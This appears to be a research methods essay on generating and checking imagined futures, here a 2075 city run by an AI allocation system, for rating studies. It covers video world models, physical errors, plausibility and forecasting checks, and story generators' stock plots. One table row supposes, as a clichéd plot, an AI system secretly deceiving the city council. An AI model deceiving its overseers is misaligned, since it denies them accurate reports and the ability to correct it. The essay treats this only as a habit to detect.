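Developers can generate scenes up to two minutes long, but researchers who want a reliable scene should plan for about a minute, which costs roughly six dollars to generate.

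### One prompt, many worlds

Genie 4 doesn't keep a lasting three-dimensional model of a place, and 凤凰网 reports that users can't re-enter a session after it ends. Rerunning the prompt doesn't recreate the place either. *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds* describes Genie 3's results as "a little different each time". Raters also walk in different directions, so if twenty explore the appeals office, one may find a bright lobby and another a corridor with a broken light. Their ratings will partly reflect that difference.

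With Genie 4, researchers can't return to the moment before a rater turned left and see what was on the right. This is a disadvantage compared with a society of agents, whose program can save the whole state of a simulated city on Monday morning and restart from it as often as researchers like.

Recording one person's exploration makes ratings comparable, because all the raters judge the same minute of video. The Project Genie app lets users download videos of their explorations, and researchers who use the developer version could save the video along with every key press and typed instruction. But raters who watch a recording lose the freedom to look around, which was the reason for using a world model.

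Researchers can test whether this freedom matters by pairing raters. One rater in each pair explores the office, and the other watches a recording of that session. Both see the same frames, so a consistent difference between their ratings would come from steering. Differences between pairs would show how much the ratings depend on which office the model generated.

Connection delay can also make live exploration worse for some raters than for others. 凤凰网 reports that on a fast connection, the picture responds to a key press within 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and to a typed change within one or two seconds. The controls become jerky when network delay exceeds 150 milliseconds, and the service runs only in data centers in the United States. A rater far from them might find the city unpleasant because the picture stutters.

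### Physical errors and drift

*Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists mistakes that viewers noticed in Google's own demonstrations. A second castle appears as the camera moves, a square tower becomes round, and a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt specified no helmet. These anecdotes come from clips that Google chose and shortened, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Popular AI also notes that Google's launch examples came without a physics benchmark that others could repeat.

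*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025) tested how well earlier video generators predict physical events. Motamed, Culp and colleagues filmed 66 simple events, such as objects colliding or sinking, twice each from three angles. They gave the models the start of a video and had them predict the next five seconds. They scored where, when and how much things moved, on a scale where 100 meant a prediction matched the real video as well as the second real take did. The best model scored 29.5.

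OpenAI's Sora scored only 10, even though its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. Given pairs of one real video and one Sora video, a language model picked the real one 55.6 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. A scene can therefore look real and still show events that wouldn't happen in the real world.

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used human judges instead. On its hard set of actions, the best model produced a video that both matched the prompt and obeyed everyday physics only 22 percent of the time. Violations of conservation of mass and momentum were especially common. The models in both studies are well out of date, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, so the scores are less useful than the finding that a video can look right and still get the physics wrong.

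World simulators may also make more errors when the future they simulate is unfamiliar. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video models on simple simulated motion whose exact laws they knew. The models predicted accurately on cases like those in training. On unfamiliar cases, they imitated the most similar training example instead of applying the law, matching color ahead of size, speed or shape. If large models do the same, they will show a machine from 2075 moving like whatever it most resembles in today's footage.

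Many physical errors won't affect a rating much. A cup that falls too slowly, for example, has little to do with how the city treats people. But an error in how Dorota's father walks would matter. He is a stroke survivor, and the AI system cut his care because he walked well on the day of his test. If the model shows him striding across the kitchen, raters will think the cut was fair.

Researchers can measure drift before showing anything to raters. They could start twenty sessions from the same prompt and use scripted key presses to look at a mural for five seconds, turn away for thirty, and turn back. Two people would then independently record whether the mural had changed. Even if it stayed the same in all twenty sessions, the simulator could still be unreliable, since one with a 14 percent failure rate would produce that result about 5 percent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

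### Combining a written history with rendered scenes

Even with perfect physics, an explorable world couldn't show most of the 2075 city. The housing system began in 2061, and a minute in March 2075 can't show how fourteen years of it affected a family. The rule that only the panel can change a decision isn't visible. A walk down one street shows who is outside that afternoon, but not how the system distributes care among 600,000 people. Dorota might look upset, but a viewer couldn't tell from her face whether she is worried about her father or angry at the council.

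Generated dialogue doesn't solve this. People speak about 150 words a minute, so a character who talked without pause for a two-minute session could say about 300 words, less than a page. Written documents in the scene don't help much either. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that Genie 3 often produced legible text only when the prompt supplied it, so a notice on the wall may be gibberish unless researchers include its text in the prompt.

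Scenery also evokes feelings unrelated to the premise. A full park on a Tuesday afternoon is an important consequence of ending paid work, but on video it looks like a pleasant present-day Sunday. The rater has to know that it is Tuesday and that most of the people there have no job to return to.

Text can provide all of this cheaply, so researchers should probably let a written history carry the argument and use video only for what is hard to imagine from words. A fifteen-minute version for the 2075 city could contain about 2,800 words of history and story, which take twelve minutes to read, and three recorded scenes of one minute each:

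| Scene | What it adds | What the text has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Dorota's apartment in the morning | How much room two people have | How the system chose the apartment, and whether they can leave it |
| The park on Tuesday afternoon | What a weekday without work looks and sounds like | How many people have jobs, and what everyone lives on |
| The waiting room of the appeals panel | How crowded it is and how the staff behave | The six-week wait, and how often appeals succeed |

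Each recording needs the same checks as a written scene. If the ledger lists two rooms for the apartment and the video shows four, raters may believe the video.

In a matched pair, such as the one that compares the AI system with the care office, both groups of raters can watch the same videos, because the views of the apartment and the park don't show who makes the decisions. If researchers generated new videos for each version, incidental differences, such as warmer light in the care office version, could affect the ratings.

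A third group should read the text without any video. Immersion may make reactions more realistic, as Rahwan and colleagues expect, but higher ratings from the groups with video wouldn't show that it had, because those raters might just have found the park pretty. To test this, some raters could watch a video of the same park in drizzle. If they rate the city lower than raters who saw the original video, the video is adding noise to the ratings.

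## Checking whether a generated future is plausible

A scenario can be free of contradictions, and even look convincing on video, but still describe something that would never follow from its premise. Suppose a telling has half the residents of the 2075 city flee within a month of the first care cuts. If no real city would empty that fast, raters will be marking the city down for the generator's mistake. Researchers therefore have to check plausibility separately, and asking "Is this plausible?" won't do, because that question merges four others:

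| Question | Example from the 2075 city |
|---|---|
| Is it physically possible? | Can the city's carers work all the hours that the system hands out? |
| Do the causes lead to the effects? | Would one good walking test make the system halve a stroke survivor's care? |
| Would people and institutions act this way? | Would an elected council keep a system that makes this mistake? |
| How probable is it? | What are the chances that any city will hand housing and care to an AI system by 2075? |

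Raters can score a future differently on how likely it is and on whether it plausibly follows from its premise. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, asked experts to score risks of new technologies from 1 to 5 on how likely each risk was and on whether it plausibly followed from the technology. For an imaginary app for arranging assisted deaths, risks proposed by AI agents and by people scored about the same on likelihood (3.79 and 3.81), but the agents' risks scored lower on following from the app (3.73, against 4.04). A single score, like the plausibility ratings that Barnett and colleagues collected from lay readers, can't show such a difference.

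### Why detail lowers probability

Suppose a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is only 11 percent:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

The claims in a coherent story usually depend on one another, so the general rule multiplies the chance of each claim given the ones before it:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

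If each of the ten claims had a 95 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten are true would be only about 60 percent. Adding a detail multiplies this probability by at most 1, so it can never make the story more likely. But it often makes the story feel more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A rater's sense that Dorota's week is realistic is therefore poor evidence that it is probable.

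Any scenario detailed enough to rate is almost certain not to happen exactly as written, so researchers should judge it as one example of a class of futures. Suppose 30,000 residents of the city receive care, the system reviews each case once a year, and one decision in twenty is wrong. A particular resident then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a wrong decision in a given week, but the system makes about 29 wrong decisions across the city every week. Weeks like Dorota's would therefore be common.

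A plausibility check should test whether such a system would wrongly cut some people's care and whether the cut would affect families in roughly this way. Dorota's name and her choir don't need checking, but the six-week wait for an appeal does, because raters would probably score the city differently if the wait were two days.

### Causal links and precedents

The cheapest check is to write the scenario as a chain of causes and effects and examine each link. For each one, researchers can ask what else has to be true, who could prevent the effect, and whether it would have happened anyway. Take this invented chain:

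> The system misjudges some residents' care. → Thousands of families leave the city. → The tram network closes.

The first link is weak because a family that leaves gives up the home the system assigned it, and nothing on the premise sheet provides another one elsewhere. Many families would probably stay and appeal.

Researchers can then compare the remaining links with base rates, meaning how often similar things happen now. If 8 percent of people who lose care hours appeal today, but 90 percent do in the scenario, the scenario needs a reason for the increase. The reason may be that people without jobs have more time to fill in forms.

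No past city has resembled this one, but parts of it have precedents, such as retirement, mass layoffs and towns that live on oil income. Earlier technologies can also show how long an effect takes. Fröhling and colleagues give the example of photo-editing software, which had people worried about manipulated images in the 1990s. That worry later grew into a wider loss of trust in journalism, which led newsrooms to set up forensic verification teams. Researchers should choose their precedents before working out what each one implies, or they may keep only those that support the scenario.

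### Agents propose and experts judge

Domain experts can check links that have no close precedent. Fröhling and colleagues carried out the fullest test so far of dividing the work between AI agents, which proposed consequences, and experts, who judged them. They chose four technologies at very different stages:

| Technology | Readiness level | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 9 | Offers conversation and emotional support |
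| AI toy | 7 | Answers children's science questions |
| Griefbot | 5 | Imitates a dead relative, using old messages |
| Death App | 2 | Matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying |

The last one falls below level 4, the minimum that Rahwan and colleagues recommend for experiments on future technology.

The agents used a brainstorming method called the Futures Wheel. They listed what could follow from a technology, then what could follow from each of those consequences, for three rounds. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini worked separately, each with a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90 percent of the third-round consequences were risks. The researchers ran the procedure 30 times per technology. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which they reduced to 27 to 47 distinct risks.

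For comparison, 42 experts and 42 lay people used the same method, and 36 of these 84 people could ask an AI for suggestions. Another 170 experts then rated 103 of the agents' risks, and 120 more rated 89 risks from the human sessions. None of them knew whether a risk came from an agent or a person. These are the averages for risks from agents and from people who worked without AI help:

| | AI toy: agents / people | Griefbot: agents / people | Death App: agents / people |
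|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Plausibly follows from the technology | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| Reader must learn a lot first | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

A systemic risk is one that spreads widely through society, for example by affecting public health or fundamental rights. The agents clearly proposed more of these than the humans did. In the detailed results shown here, the agents' risks scored about a quarter of a point higher on severity than the humans' risks. Likelihood was about equal except for the griefbot, where the agents' risks scored higher. These results don't support the statement in the paper's text that experts considered the humans' risks more likely and more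 severe.

The groups also described different kinds of harm. The agents wrote about overloaded courts and fragmented regulation, and never mentioned the environment. Lay people wrote about harm to themselves and those around them, such as losing a job or losing touch with reality. Experts working without AI help also often focused on personal harms like these. Of the griefbot risks they listed, 12 percent counted as systemic, compared with 43 percent of the lay people's.

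In interviews, seven specialists, whom the paper calls domain leaders, reviewed the lists of risks for the three less mature technologies. They rejected some risks because they didn't think the technology could plausibly cause them. One doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse, and another thought it a stretch to blame griefbot companies for suicide rates. The specialists added 19 risks that the agents had missed. For example, a child might tell a toy about abuse, and the information might never reach an adult who could help.

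This is good evidence that agents can lengthen a list of consequences and that specialists can improve it, but the ratings are weaker evidence that the risks are real. Different panels rated the agents' and the people's risks, so a stricter second panel could explain part of the gap. The specialists also disagreed about how many of the Death App risks were systemic, with one judging 58 percent to be and another 92 percent.

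The likelihood scores are the hardest to believe. Many of the agents' risks were chains of several steps, such as one from the Death App to mass health crises, loss of life and international outrage. Each added step makes a chain less likely, so these risks should score low. Yet the Death App's risks averaged about the same likelihood as the AI toy's, even though the app exists only as a concept and families are already testing the toy. The experts may have been scoring how easily they could follow each chain. So the study shows that experts can work with a technology below level 4, but not that their judgments of it are accurate.

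Expertise doesn't guarantee good probabilities, even for the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) did about equally well on 38 questions from 2022 that had been settled by mid-2025.

Members of a panel can also share blind spots. Of the 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68 percent were men. Of those with a recorded region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe, and two people were from Africa. Kieslich and colleagues argue for including lay people in such work, partly because they notice side effects in everyday life that specialists overlook. For the 2075 city, researchers could ask housing officials and carers whether each link would hold, and ask people who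 depend on home care what is missing from the scenario.

### Asking forecasting systems

Experts are expensive, and AI systems can now estimate the probability of many events about as well as the best human forecasters. These systems are useful for checking steps of a generated future that can later be confirmed or ruled out, such as whether any large city will let an AI system make final housing decisions by the end of 2028.

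Several tests suggest that AI models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it sells human forecasts, but the institute mentions the same weakness.

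*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a direct contest without that problem. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Good averages can still hide bad individual forecasts. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave AI agents 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and let them search only material published before then. They scored each forecast by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over N questions:

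Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The leading agents matched the prediction market Polymarket on the 54 questions that allowed a comparison. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the models' average score was worse than 0.25 both with and without searching. Some agents trusted a specific rumor over a newer official statement, or applied a correct fact to the wrong case, such as by using a different coin's production schedule.

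Scenarios also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if a premise were true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what causes the outcome. Suppose a system predicts that cities with AI allocation will have more complaints about housing. The prediction could be correct because cities adopt AI when their housing offices are already failing. To isolate the effect of AI, the forecaster has to compare cities that are alike in other ways. Alexander describes an attempt to measure this skill with *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game,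 change one thing and see what follows, so they know the true causal effect.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the settled questions on ForecastBench lean toward the shortest time horizons. A forecasting system's success over weeks or months is little evidence that its estimate for 2075 is accurate. Researchers should therefore use these systems for near-term steps and treat longer forecasts as one more opinion.

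### Testing a generator on the past

Researchers can test how well a generator models social change without waiting decades for the outcome. They can give it only information from before a known period, ask it to write what follows, and compare the results with history. However, a current model has already been trained on accounts of that history.

The simplest approach is to tell the model to ignore facts from after a cutoff date. The prompts in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instruct a model to use only facts that were public before the cutoff and to leave out anything it can't date with confidence. But the later facts are still in the model and may influence its answer. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing a date after the models' training data ends. They also screen web pages, and their automatic reviewer withheld 16 percent of the 302,561 pages it checked. This works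 well for events a few months ahead, but that is too short a period to test a story about social change.

A longer test needs a model trained only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides a separate model for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds chat models on the same principle and describes the accuracy of such models as a conservative lower bound on what can be forecast. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on books and records from 1700 to 1913.

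Keeping later knowledge out of a model is hard even when its training text has a cutoff date. Luo and colleagues report that an earlier model with a 1930 cutoff could name who was American president in 1936. Scanned books can contain modern library notes, and developers often use answers written by a modern model to teach a model to chat. Luo and colleagues removed such notes and allowed only answers whose words, apart from common function words, came from the old source text.

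They then measured how unexpected each of 2,344 historical events was to a model:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description of the event) / length of the description in bytes

This number rose for events after the cutoff in models trained on historical text, but stayed fairly flat in an ordinary modern model, as expected if that model had read about all the events.

These studies test knowledge and prediction, but researchers could use the same models to test scenario writing. They might give the 1913 model the premise that most American families own a car by 1930, ask for a hundred consequences, and have historians check how many of the major consequences that actually followed, such as traffic deaths and the spread of suburbs, are on the list. Scoring the model by the share of its consequences that came true would be less fair, because a consequence that never happened may still have been plausible.

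A poor result would be hard to interpret. The 1913 model might miss the suburbs because it is weak, even if people could have foreseen them. It answered 43 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 77 percent for a smaller modern model. A good result would not necessarily apply to the much larger model that writes about 2075. The test is most useful for finding the kinds of consequence that generators overlook, such as slow changes in where people live.

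### Futures that nobody can validate

All of these checks compare a scenario with what people already know. For a radically unfamiliar future, there may be no expert or record to consult, and a strict plausibility filter could remove the cases that most need judging.

Forecasts of AI progress suggest that filtering out unlikely premises can exclude futures that actually happen. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of hard problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A study that dropped every premise below 10 percent would have excluded a future that arrived within months. Asking more sources may not help, because they can share the same mistake. For example, every published forecast overestimated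 one film's opening weekend, and when Wang and colleagues' agents looked up the film, they found that consensus and repeated it.

Conditional ratings get around much of this problem, because raters judge only how good a future would be if it happened. A decision-maker can combine the ratings with forecasters' probabilities later:

expected value = Σ P(s) × V(s)

Here P(s) is the probability of future s, V(s) is the raters' judgment of how good it would be, and the sum runs over all the futures considered. If forecasters raise the probability of the 2075 city from 1 percent to 20 percent, only P changes, so nobody has to collect new ratings.

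However, the condition covers only the premise, so everything the scenario presents as a consequence still has to follow from it. "If an AI system allocated care" is a fair condition, even if it is unlikely. But if the story adds that residents stop speaking to their families, and gives no reason why allocation would cause this, raters will blame the system for an effect the generator made up. Researchers therefore don't have to check whether the premise is probable, but they still have to check that the world is possible, that the causes would produce the effects described, and that people behave believably.

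If a premise is impossible, each rater has to repair it before judging it, and raters may repair it differently. Suppose the sheet gives every household the largest apartment in the city. One rater may picture identical apartments for everyone, another may picture huge new towers, and a third may ignore the claim. The average of their ratings would not describe any one future. A city that pays everyone an income without any revenue has the same problem, because whether life there is good depends on who ends up paying.

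Sometimes an impossible detail only serves the plot. If Dorota's brother visits from another continent in ten minutes, the physics hardly matters to a rater judging whether families can stay close. Researchers can test this by replacing the impossible detail with a possible one, such as a brother who lives two streets away, and showing that version to a second group of raters. If the ratings barely change, the impossible detail did no harm. If they change a lot, or if no possible replacement exists, the researchers should discard the scenario.

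## Detecting and reducing the generator's habits

A telling can pass every check on consistency and plausibility and still follow a plot that the generator uses for almost any premise. Suppose all five tellings of the 2075 city end with the appeals panel apologizing to a grateful family. Each ending is plausible on its own, so researchers can detect the repetition only by comparing many tellings.

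In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of a very short Franz Kafka story in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's versions resembled this. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 versions mentioned a bakery. Someone who read only one version would not have noticed the repetition.

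### How alike generated stories are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are across many kinds of request. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended queries 50 times each and compared the answers using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

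Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will look similar because they share a topic and a format. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real, but less than the raw figures suggest. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 more recent models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so now.

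*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by language models with stories by people. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote stories from 44 prompts on a Reddit writing forum, where members had posted their own stories for the same prompts. In each test, an automatic method picked which of two candidate stories had the narrative more similar to that of a reference story. On a sample of 100 tests, the method agreed with human annotators 82 percent of the time.

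For most models, the method picked the candidate written by the same model as the reference 80 to 90 percent of the time. When the reference and one candidate were both by people, it picked the human candidate only 30.8 percent of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models write something like an average human story. In a rating study, each telling can therefore seem normal while the set of tellings covers far too narrow a range.

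### Where the habits come from

Some habits come from the stories in the training data. *Culture in the Code* (2026) describes a plot in which people create an artificial being that either obeys them or turns against them. The plot goes back to Greek myths such as that of the bronze giant Talos, but the paper attributes Silicon Valley's version mostly to mid-twentieth-century English-language science fiction. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites earlier work that traced character names recurring in Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude stories to science fiction collections on a data-sharing site.

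Frequency in the training data can't fully explain a generator's habits. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current but small models by asking for a story in five slightly different ways. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 percent of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent and a character called Elias in 26.5 percent, which made the name about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. The training data is public for one of the models, OLMo, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words.

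Those later stages, known as post-training, turn a base model that merely continues text into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the preferences favor typical text. They model the reward that an answer y to a prompt x receives as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

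r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref is the probability that the base model produces it, and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters reward text for being predictable. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the researchers estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since clear writing can be both easier to predict and more helpful.

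Among equally useful answers, training on such a reward changes the base model's probabilities to

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

and β is how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. This resembles sampling at a low temperature, except that it applies to whole stories. Suppose a base model would end stories about the 2075 city with the invented probabilities in the first row:

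| | Appeal succeeds | Appeal fails | Outcome stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After training, with γ = 3 | 78% | 17% | 5% |

A mild preference for one ending has become a strong habit, even though no rater thought the other endings were worse.

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity most. In Zhang and colleagues' test on poems, a diversity score fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after training on examples, then to 10.8 percent after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. Either way, a finished chatbot writes a narrower range of stories than its base model.

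Content filters may narrow it further, as Barnett and colleagues suspected when they could not get usable stories about discrimination. Hamilton and Mimno found that many of the stories in OLMo's post-training data contain adult material or copyrighted characters. They speculate that models learn to avoid both and fall back on harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this.

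### What the habits look like in a future

Each habit can make raters judge something other than the premise. These are invented examples:

| Habit | In a telling of the 2075 city | What raters may judge instead |
|---|---|---|
| The machine obeys or rebels | A technician discovers that the AI system has been deceiving the council | A conspiracy |
| Tidy ending | The panel restores every lost hour of care, and the neighbors hold a party | A city where mistakes never last |
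| Familiar jobs and families | Dorota buys bread from a baker and asks a librarian for help | A city where most people still work |
| One culture's idea of progress | Nobody prays, and cleaner technology solves every shortage | A future for secular, Western residents |

Rebel plots are easy to recognize, but it is unclear how common they are in generated futures because studies of sameness have mostly counted other things. There is better evidence for tidiness. *StoryScope* (2026) analyzed 61,608 stories and found that AI-written ones state their themes more openly, have neater chains of cause and effect, and keep more closely to chronological order. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of one OLMo model from four stages of training continue the openings of human stories. After post-training, conflict and surprise were less common and neutral sentences were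 more common. In a generated future, less conflict could mean that nobody argues with the clerk who announces a cut to care.

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) is the most relevant study for futures. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. Nearly everywhere, the main character lived in or returned to a small town and solved a minor problem by reviving a tradition, often with a festival. The plot stayed the same even when local details changed, such as fjords in Norwegian stories and olive trees in Palestinian ones. A generator with this habit would be badly suited to a premise about radical change, because it would keep returning the setting to what it was before.

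The occupations in Hamilton and Mimno's stories support the same conclusion. Clockmakers, bakers and fishermen are out of place in a city where four in five adults have no paid job. A detailed premise sheet leaves less room for such characters than a bare request for a story, though some will probably still appear.

A master's thesis, *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), provides minor evidence about the content of the futures that models describe. Lantta asked ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for possible, probable and preferable futures, and collected 108 descriptions of 2050. The word "religion" appeared three times across all of them. Lantta finds a bias toward secular Western worldviews and clear differences between the futures the models presented as probable and as preferable. The thesis did not collect descriptions from people, who might also leave religion out.

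### How a habit distorts ratings

A rating can be written as a sum:

rating = premise effect + telling effect + rater error

Researchers want the premise effect. The telling effect is whatever one version adds or takes away, such as a likable main character. Rater error includes differences in mood, taste and strictness. If k tellings each have m separate raters, the average rating of the premise has an error variance of

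s_t/k + s_e/(km)

where s_t is the variance between tellings and s_e is the variance between ratings of the same telling. With invented values of 0.3 for s_t and 0.9 for s_e, twelve raters could give these results:

| Tellings | Raters per telling | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.10 |

The raters' time is the same in every row. With a single telling, even a thousand raters could not bring the error variance below 0.3, because that telling's peculiarities would affect every rating. Twelve tellings with one rater each give the smallest error, but researchers then can't distinguish a grim telling from a harsh rater. With several raters per telling, they can estimate s_t by subtracting s_e/m from the variance of the tellings' average ratings.

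The formula assumes that the telling effects vary around zero. If the generator gives every telling a happy ending worth h points, the average settles at the premise effect plus h, however many tellings there are. The expected squared error is then

h² + s_t/k + s_e/(km)

If h is 0.8, four tellings with three raters each give an expected squared error of 0.79. Increasing the tellings to a hundred would only reduce the error to 0.646, nearly all of it from the happy ending.

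A strong habit also makes the tellings more alike, which lowers s_t and so reduces the study's reported margin of error. Close agreement between tellings is therefore not a sign that researchers have measured the premise well.

Comparing the ratings of two premises cancels out the generator's habit only if the habit raises both ratings by the same amount. Suppose the generator tends to end with a public official fixing the problem. In the 2075 city, the official restores the care that Dorota's father lost. In a version where care works as it does today, he may have lost nothing, so the official has little to fix. The habit would then raise the rating of the AI system and barely change the rating of the alternative.

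Using models from several companies helps with habits specific to one model, but many models share other habits. Xu and colleagues scored each plot element by how rarely it reappeared when a model continued the same story 20 times from earlier points. LLaMA-3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher against GPT-4's continuations than against LLaMA-3's own, while human stories scored more than 6 points higher than LLaMA-3's. In Thennal and Hatzel's tests, when a model's story was the reference and the candidates were one story by a person and one by a model, the human story won only 9.2 to 16.8 percent of the time. The models may have learned from similar data, from one another's output, or from raters with the same taste for typical text.

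### Swapping the generator and the ending

Before collecting ratings, researchers can look for habits by counting how often the same elements appear in outlines for different premises. They could generate 50 short outlines for the 2075 city and 50 for an unrelated premise, such as a town that changes its bus fares. If a brave whistleblower appears in 30 of the city outlines and 28 of the bus fare outlines, the whistleblower is probably a habit. If full choirs on weekday afternoons appear in 30 of the city outlines and none of the bus fare outlines, they are probably a consequence of the premise, and researchers should keep them.

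A language model can count repeated plot elements if asked a specific question about each outline. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a continuation contained a similar plot element, its answers correlated with people's judgments at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity. A general similarity score could therefore miss a shared plot when two stories have little else in common.

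The generator-swap test measures what the choice of generator does to the ratings. Different writers receive the same premise sheets, consequences and timelines, and separate raters judge the results. Two premises, three writers, four tellings of each premise by each writer and three raters per telling make 72 readings, or 18 hours at fifteen minutes each. The average ratings out of 10 might look like this (all invented):

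| Writer | AI system allocates care | Care office allocates care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.2 | 6.1 | −0.9 |
| Model B | 5.6 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
| Human writers | 3.9 | 6.0 | −2.1 |

If researchers had used only the two models, they would have trusted the result. Judging by the human stories, either both models portray life under the AI system too favorably or the human writers dislike such systems. Researchers would have to read the model and human stories to find out which, and they should use several human writers so that one person's habits don't bias the comparison as a model's would.

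The ending-swap test isolates the effect of one habit, how the generator ends its stories. Researchers keep the premise and every scene except the last, write two endings, and assign raters to them at random. Suppose a resident called Henryk filed an appeal in January and the panel hears it on the story's final day. He wins in one version and loses in the other. If the first averages 6.5 out of 10 and the second 3.5, the ending alone accounts for the 3-point difference. Kahneman's finding about the weight of endings gives some reason to expect a large effect.

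The two averages can also correct the habit. If the timeline says that three appeals in ten succeed, researchers can weight the endings accordingly:

0.3 × 6.5 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 4.4

A generator that lets Henryk win in nine out of ten tellings would instead produce an average of 6.2. The difference of 1.8 points is h for this habit. The correction works only if the timeline specifies how often appeals succeed, because otherwise nobody knows what the weights should be.

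*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar technique to train a reward model for stories. A language model rewrote human stories under tight restrictions, for example by changing only the ending, and the rewrites were treated as the worse versions. For an ending swap, both versions have to be equally well written. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the same writer produce both endings and have an editor who doesn't know the purpose of the test check their quality.

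### Methods for getting more varied tellings

Changing what a story is about seems to reduce the generator's habits more than rewording the instructions does. Xu and colleagues tried 20 wordings and found that uniqueness scores barely changed. The story idea mattered more, since ideas that led people to write unusual stories also tended to lead GPT-4 to do so (a correlation of 0.48). This supports naming subtopics, as Barnett and colleagues did with their list of impacts, and drawing different consequences for each telling. Dator's four types of future can also serve as subtopics, although "collapse" and "transformation" have their own stock plots.

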